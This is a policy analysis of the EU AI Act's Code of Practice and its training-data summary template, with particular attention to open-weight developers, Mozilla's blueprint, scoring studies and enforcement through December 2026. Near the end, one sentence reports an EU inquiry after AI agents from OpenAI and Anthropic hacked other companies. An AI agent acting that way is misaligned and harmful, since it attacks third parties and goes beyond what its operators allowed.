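Providers must take the release strategy into account when choosing safeguards, which must withstand attempts to remove them, such as fine-tuning. One suggested safeguard is to withhold the weights at first. If a provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as delaying release, tightening the licence, or withdrawing the model. Use restrictions are therefore again an option for the most capable models, though models with such restrictions may no longer qualify as open source. For open-weight models, these measures are useful mainly before publication.

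Other measures are easier for open developers. They have to protect the weights from theft only until they publish them. A closed model is exempt from the security commitment altogether if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because an attacker would gain little by stealing it. Providers must also give independent evaluators free access to their models, and one accepted way to do this is to offer a public download. But evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safety mitigations, which may not be the one the provider released.

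The chapter reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large model and two smaller ones together, does most of the safety work on the largest, and has little left to do for the others.

Another developer's open-weight model could also serve as the reference, although the chapter does not name open-weight models in this test. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

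1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
2. The signatory has enough insight into its design, capabilities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its systemic risks unacceptable.

Open weights help a signatory meet the second condition. Under the chapter, a signatory is presumed to have enough insight if it has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, "including the model parameters". A download supplies the parameters but not necessarily details of the training or the safeguards, so a download alone does not trigger the presumption. A signatory with incomplete information must allow a wider safety margin.

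The new model must then score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must not raise materially different risk scenarios or have known differences that would make it more dangerous. If it passes for a given risk, the provider does not have to offer outside evaluators access to study that risk. If it passes for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly report updates. Open-weight models from before July 2025 meet the first condition without a report, but they are little use as references for today's most capable models, which would score well above them.

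Hugging Face objected mainly to the compulsory list of risks in this part of the Code. It accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable, but argued in March 2025 that the other three (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) had no established scientific method that a small developer could use to prove diligence. It said large companies could produce something that looked like proof, while open projects that depend on shared methods could not. The final text kept all four risks. Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and allow simplified compliance for smaller companies. Simplified compliance may reduce the burden on these companies, but it does not supply the missing methods.

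### Fewer duties for open developers, more disclosure from everyone

Mozilla asked in 2023 for proportionate obligations that reflected the benefits of open-source development, and Hugging Face wanted relief for open models and more public disclosure overall. Setting different duties for different providers can satisfy both requests when an open release already makes that information public.

This works less well for facts that the weights do not reveal. An exempt open-source developer does not have to prepare the form's entries on energy use, data selection or measures against bias, and may never publish that information either. The exemption can leave the authorities with less documentation on an open model than on a closed one. Requiring those few entries from everyone would fix this with a modest burden on open developers, but Article 53(2) prevents it for models that qualify for the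 exemption.

Disclosure rules that apply to everyone can also help open developers. Hugging Face pointed out that developers who want to document their training data may fear disproportionate legal scrutiny if their competitors stay silent. A general duty to publish would reduce that disadvantage, but confidential documentation from closed providers does little to reduce it. The Code leaves most publication voluntary, so this benefit has to come mainly from the compulsory training-data summary.

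## The public summary of training data

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that the open-source exemption does not cover the training-data summary. The AI Office drew up the template alongside the Code. It considered comments from 111 stakeholders and discussed the draft with working groups of the AI Board and the European Parliament.

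Mozilla's position on the training data summary is better documented than its position on any other part of the rules. Gahntz wrote a complete alternative template with Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of Open Future, and they published it more than a year before the official one.

### Who needs to know about training data

According to recital 107 of the Act, the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to enforce their rights. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed?*, read this phrase broadly and described several groups who need the information:

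- Authors and publishers want to check whether a provider had lawful access to their works and respected their opt-outs.
- People whose personal data a provider has collected cannot ask to see, correct or delete it unless they know about it. This applies even if the model never reproduces the data, because storing it already affects their privacy.
- Researchers cannot replicate results or trace a model's behaviour to its causes without well-documented data.
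- Companies that build on a model can test it for discrimination more precisely if they know what went into it, and people who suffer discrimination have a better chance of proving it.
- Smaller AI companies struggle to find good data when established competitors keep their sources and licensing deals secret.

The brief also mentions consumers, children, and cultural, religious and linguistic diversity. The breadth of the list determines how much a provider has to publish. A newspaper mainly needs to know where the data came from, while someone studying bias also needs to know what the developer filtered out.

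AI companies object that much of this is a trade secret. The June brief replies that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), which Warso wrote with Gahntz that December, gives a fuller answer. It responds to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wanted trade secrets safeguarded "at all costs". Warso and Gahntz propose a test in two steps, based on the EU's Trade Secrets Directive:

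1. Decide whether the information is a trade secret at all. It must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be something the company has taken reasonable steps to protect. A dataset that anyone can download is not secret.
2. If it is a trade secret, decide whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the company's interest. The directive allows EU or national law to require disclosure on such grounds.

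This works well for public datasets and standard cleaning tools, but less well for the proportions of a developer's data mix. Warso and Gahntz doubt that competitors would gain much from high-level information about composition. Yet the June brief argues that secrecy about training data can be a significant competitive advantage, and that disclosure would help start-ups find good sources. If the information is that useful to competitors, it presumably has commercial value, so publishing it has to be justified by the public interest.

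### The blueprint and its second version

The brief's annex contained a "blueprint" for the template with four parts: general information, data sources and datasets, diversity, and processing. The second version followed in September 2024, after feedback and a workshop with experts from industry, universities and civil society. Warso, Keller and Gahntz (2024) explain in *Sufficiently detailed summary* that the main change was to connect sources with datasets, by having providers list the sources of each dataset. A source is where data comes from, such as a website, and a dataset is the processed collection a developer makes from it. Under the first version, providers could list the two separately, so readers could not always tell which sources belonged to which dataset.

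The full text of *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) contains several smaller changes. It drops the questions about ethical review, asks for the legal basis only where a provider processes personal data, and asks for estimates of diversity only "where feasible". It also adds fields for the names of web crawlers, the size of each dataset, and synthetic data (data that an AI model has generated).

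### What the Commission adopted

The Commission published its template on 24 July 2025. "Modality" in the table means a type of content, such as text or video.

| Subject | Blueprint, version 2.0 | Commission's template | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size | Number of works, tokens, datasets and gigabytes | One of three ranges for each modality | Weakened |
| Datasets | All of them, with size, share of the total, owner and language | Names of large public datasets; general description of other public ones | Weakened |
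| Commercially licensed data | Source, licence and whether the deal is exclusive | Whether any licences exist, and for which modalities | Weakened |
| Other private datasets | Source and any licence | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Weakened |
| Scraped data | Crawler names and methods; top domains for each modality | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; top domains | Mostly adopted |
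| User data | The products it came from | A general description of those products | Mostly adopted |
| Synthetic data | How the provider generated it | Which models generated it | Adopted in another form |
| Dates | A range for every source | Latest date overall, the crawling period, and dates for some public datasets | Weakened |
| Copyright opt-outs | Measures to respect them | Measures to respect them | Adopted |
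| Personal data | Legal basis, protective measures and anonymisation | No dedicated field | Left out |
| Diversity | Steps taken and estimated proportions | Languages; other characteristics if the information is readily available | Weakened |
| Filtering, sampling and labelling | Methods and their effect on the data | Measures against illegal content | Mostly left out |

The size ranges are very wide. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, falls into the top range, as would a model trained on ten times as many.

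The rule on public datasets also leaves a gap. A dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data a provider used for a given modality, so there can be at most 33 large datasets per modality. A provider that trained on 200 public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them.

The domain list is more demanding than the table suggests. Providers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. A large company that scraped 10 million domains would have to list a million. The blueprint called for "the top 5 percent or 100 000 domains" per modality, which could have produced a much shorter list. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so one that scraped 10 million would list 1,000.

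### The verdicts and the Commission's reasons

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) credits the template with adopting the blueprint's categories of data sources, its coverage of every training stage, and its broad view of legitimate interests. The Commission's notice covers nearly all of the brief's interests but omits children's rights. Open Future still considers much of the detail "watered down" and blames industry lobbying.

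Open Future's most specific complaint is that the template asks for a single ranking of domains that is "representative" across modalities, without defining the term. The blueprint required a separate ranking for each modality. If a model learned mostly from text, a single ranking could be full of text-heavy sites and omit the sites that supplied its images. Open Future also warns that providers could present new models as updates of old ones to benefit from the 2027 deadline.

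In August 2025, Mozilla wrote that the template partly mirrored its recommendations. Gahntz was more critical the following March. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) refer to "significant shortcomings in the template" but still call the summary the best available chance to learn what goes into the leading models.

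The European Commission says it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. It justifies the main omissions as follows:

- Rightsholders who license their data are parties to the agreement, so they already know about it.
- The exact mix of sources, and how providers curate them, is commercially sensitive.
- A list of individual works would go beyond a "summary", which under recital 107 should be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed".

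The first reason is only partly convincing. A publisher that signed a licence knows about it, but a start-up looking for data cannot tell from a ticked box which archives are covered by exclusive deals. The Commission's argument from the wording of the recital is stronger. For example, the blueprint included the metrics or similarity scores that developers use as cut-offs when filtering data. These would be valuable to researchers, but they are hard to describe as anything but technical detail.

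### The first summaries

Mozilla then funded a study of how well providers were filling in the template. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) broke the template into 242 metrics. For instance, the field for a provider's name and contact details became two metrics. An evaluator scored each metric 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), then multiplied the score by a weight for the metric's importance.

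The metrics feed into two scores, one for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and one for usefulness (accessibility and comprehension). The researchers left out fields that did not apply, so a provider that used no synthetic data lost no points for not describing any.

They found four published summaries by January 2026. They also scored a Microsoft document for Phi-4 that resembled the template, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary.

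| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

Bielik lost points because it referred readers to outside papers for details of its public datasets. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft gave a general assurance that it follows the law on personal information.

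The researchers had first searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. Some of these companies described their data elsewhere. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which lists broad categories of data, and concludes that major providers were not meeting even the diluted standard.

The results show that small teams can complete the form. This matters for Mozilla's wider position, because the summary is one of the few duties that open-source developers cannot avoid. But the four developers published their summaries before anyone could fine them, so they are probably more committed to transparency than most, and their scores are a poor guide to the industry.

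A high score also does not necessarily mean that a provider disclosed much. Bria AI did well partly because it reported training only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The researchers also could not compare most of the answers with the actual training data, so "correctness" cannot mean that they had confirmed the answers.

The scoring has other weaknesses. One person scored each document and another checked the result, and they recorded no disagreements. To reward fuller disclosure, they counted optional fields as required, so a provider can comply with the law and still lose points. The overall scores also differ from the simple averages of section scores that the method describes. Bielik's reported usefulness score is 71.11%, but its six section scores average about 83%, which would have earned a B+. The weights may explain the difference.

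Mozilla's role is another reason for caution, because Gahntz supervised the project and had helped write the blueprint. He preferred a longer template, but the researchers scored the summaries against the Commission's, which limits the effect of his preference. They acknowledge that they had not tested their metrics with rightsholders, regulators or other users.

### Publication and enforcement since August 2026

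All six of those developers have now published at least one summary. The AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group at Trinity College Dublin, keeps a running list called *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries and identified 46 models that it believes still need one.

| Developer | A model with a summary | Transparency | Usefulness | A model listed as missing one |
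|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | GPT-OSS |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C | Devstral 2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ | None |

Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France, which all release models openly, have the highest grades. Publishing weights doesn't guarantee a good summary. Phi-4's weights are public, but its summary is at the bottom of the list, and the group could find no summary for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The list of missing summaries is preliminary. It includes no Chinese models, although neither Moonshot nor Alibaba appears among the developers that have published summaries.

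The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), written a few days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, described the main defects in the summaries. Most providers said that they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but did not say which version, so nobody could look up the pages. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page rather than with its model documentation. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain point, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters.

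No provider had listed the domains it crawled. The Commission's template had kept the blueprint's requirement to list them, so a weak template cannot explain the omission. Any provider that crawled the web and left out the list appears to be in breach, and the AI Office could act on this without changing the template.

The AI Office has started using its powers, but mostly on matters other than the summary. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the first requests for information, in August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies that received them. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, and rightsholders can use them to report a missing or empty summary.

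The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary duty. There is no public record of a fine or an order to correct a summary. The most prominent cases concern security. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. On 4 December, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (Cyprus News Agency, 2026) reported that both companies were expected to face EU investigations over incidents that summer.

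### Whether disclosure leads to accountability

Even complete summaries might change little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) identifies three gaps in data transparency laws. The required information may not serve the law's stated purpose, regulators may be unable to enforce disclosure or verify the information, and publishing it may not change developers' behaviour. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both the paper and the Code's transparency chapter.

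The first gap affects the blueprint as well as the template. Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of data from access to it. An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which lets someone submit a text and find out whether it was in the training data. Checking whether data represents a population requires a large random sample or the whole dataset. The blueprint would have produced a much better description of the data, but it would not have provided access to it.

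Summaries are hard to verify because examining a trained model does not reliably show what data it learned from. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to food labels in the United States, where regulators found in 1994 that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Honest disclosure can also expose a developer to copyright or privacy lawsuits, so it may prefer the smaller risk of a penalty for disclosing too little.

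The EU is better placed to enforce its summary requirement than California, whose similar law names no enforcement agency. The AI Office can fine providers and compare a summary with the confidential documentation on how a provider obtained and selected its data. Exempt open-source providers do not have to prepare that documentation, so their summaries may be harder to check unless the providers also publish the data.

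The European Commission has ruled out checking summaries work by work, but it recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used protected content from a particular domain. This limited form of membership access would answer the question many publishers have without revealing the rest of the dataset. But such disclosure is voluntary, and a provider that has left its domain list blank has little reason to offer it.
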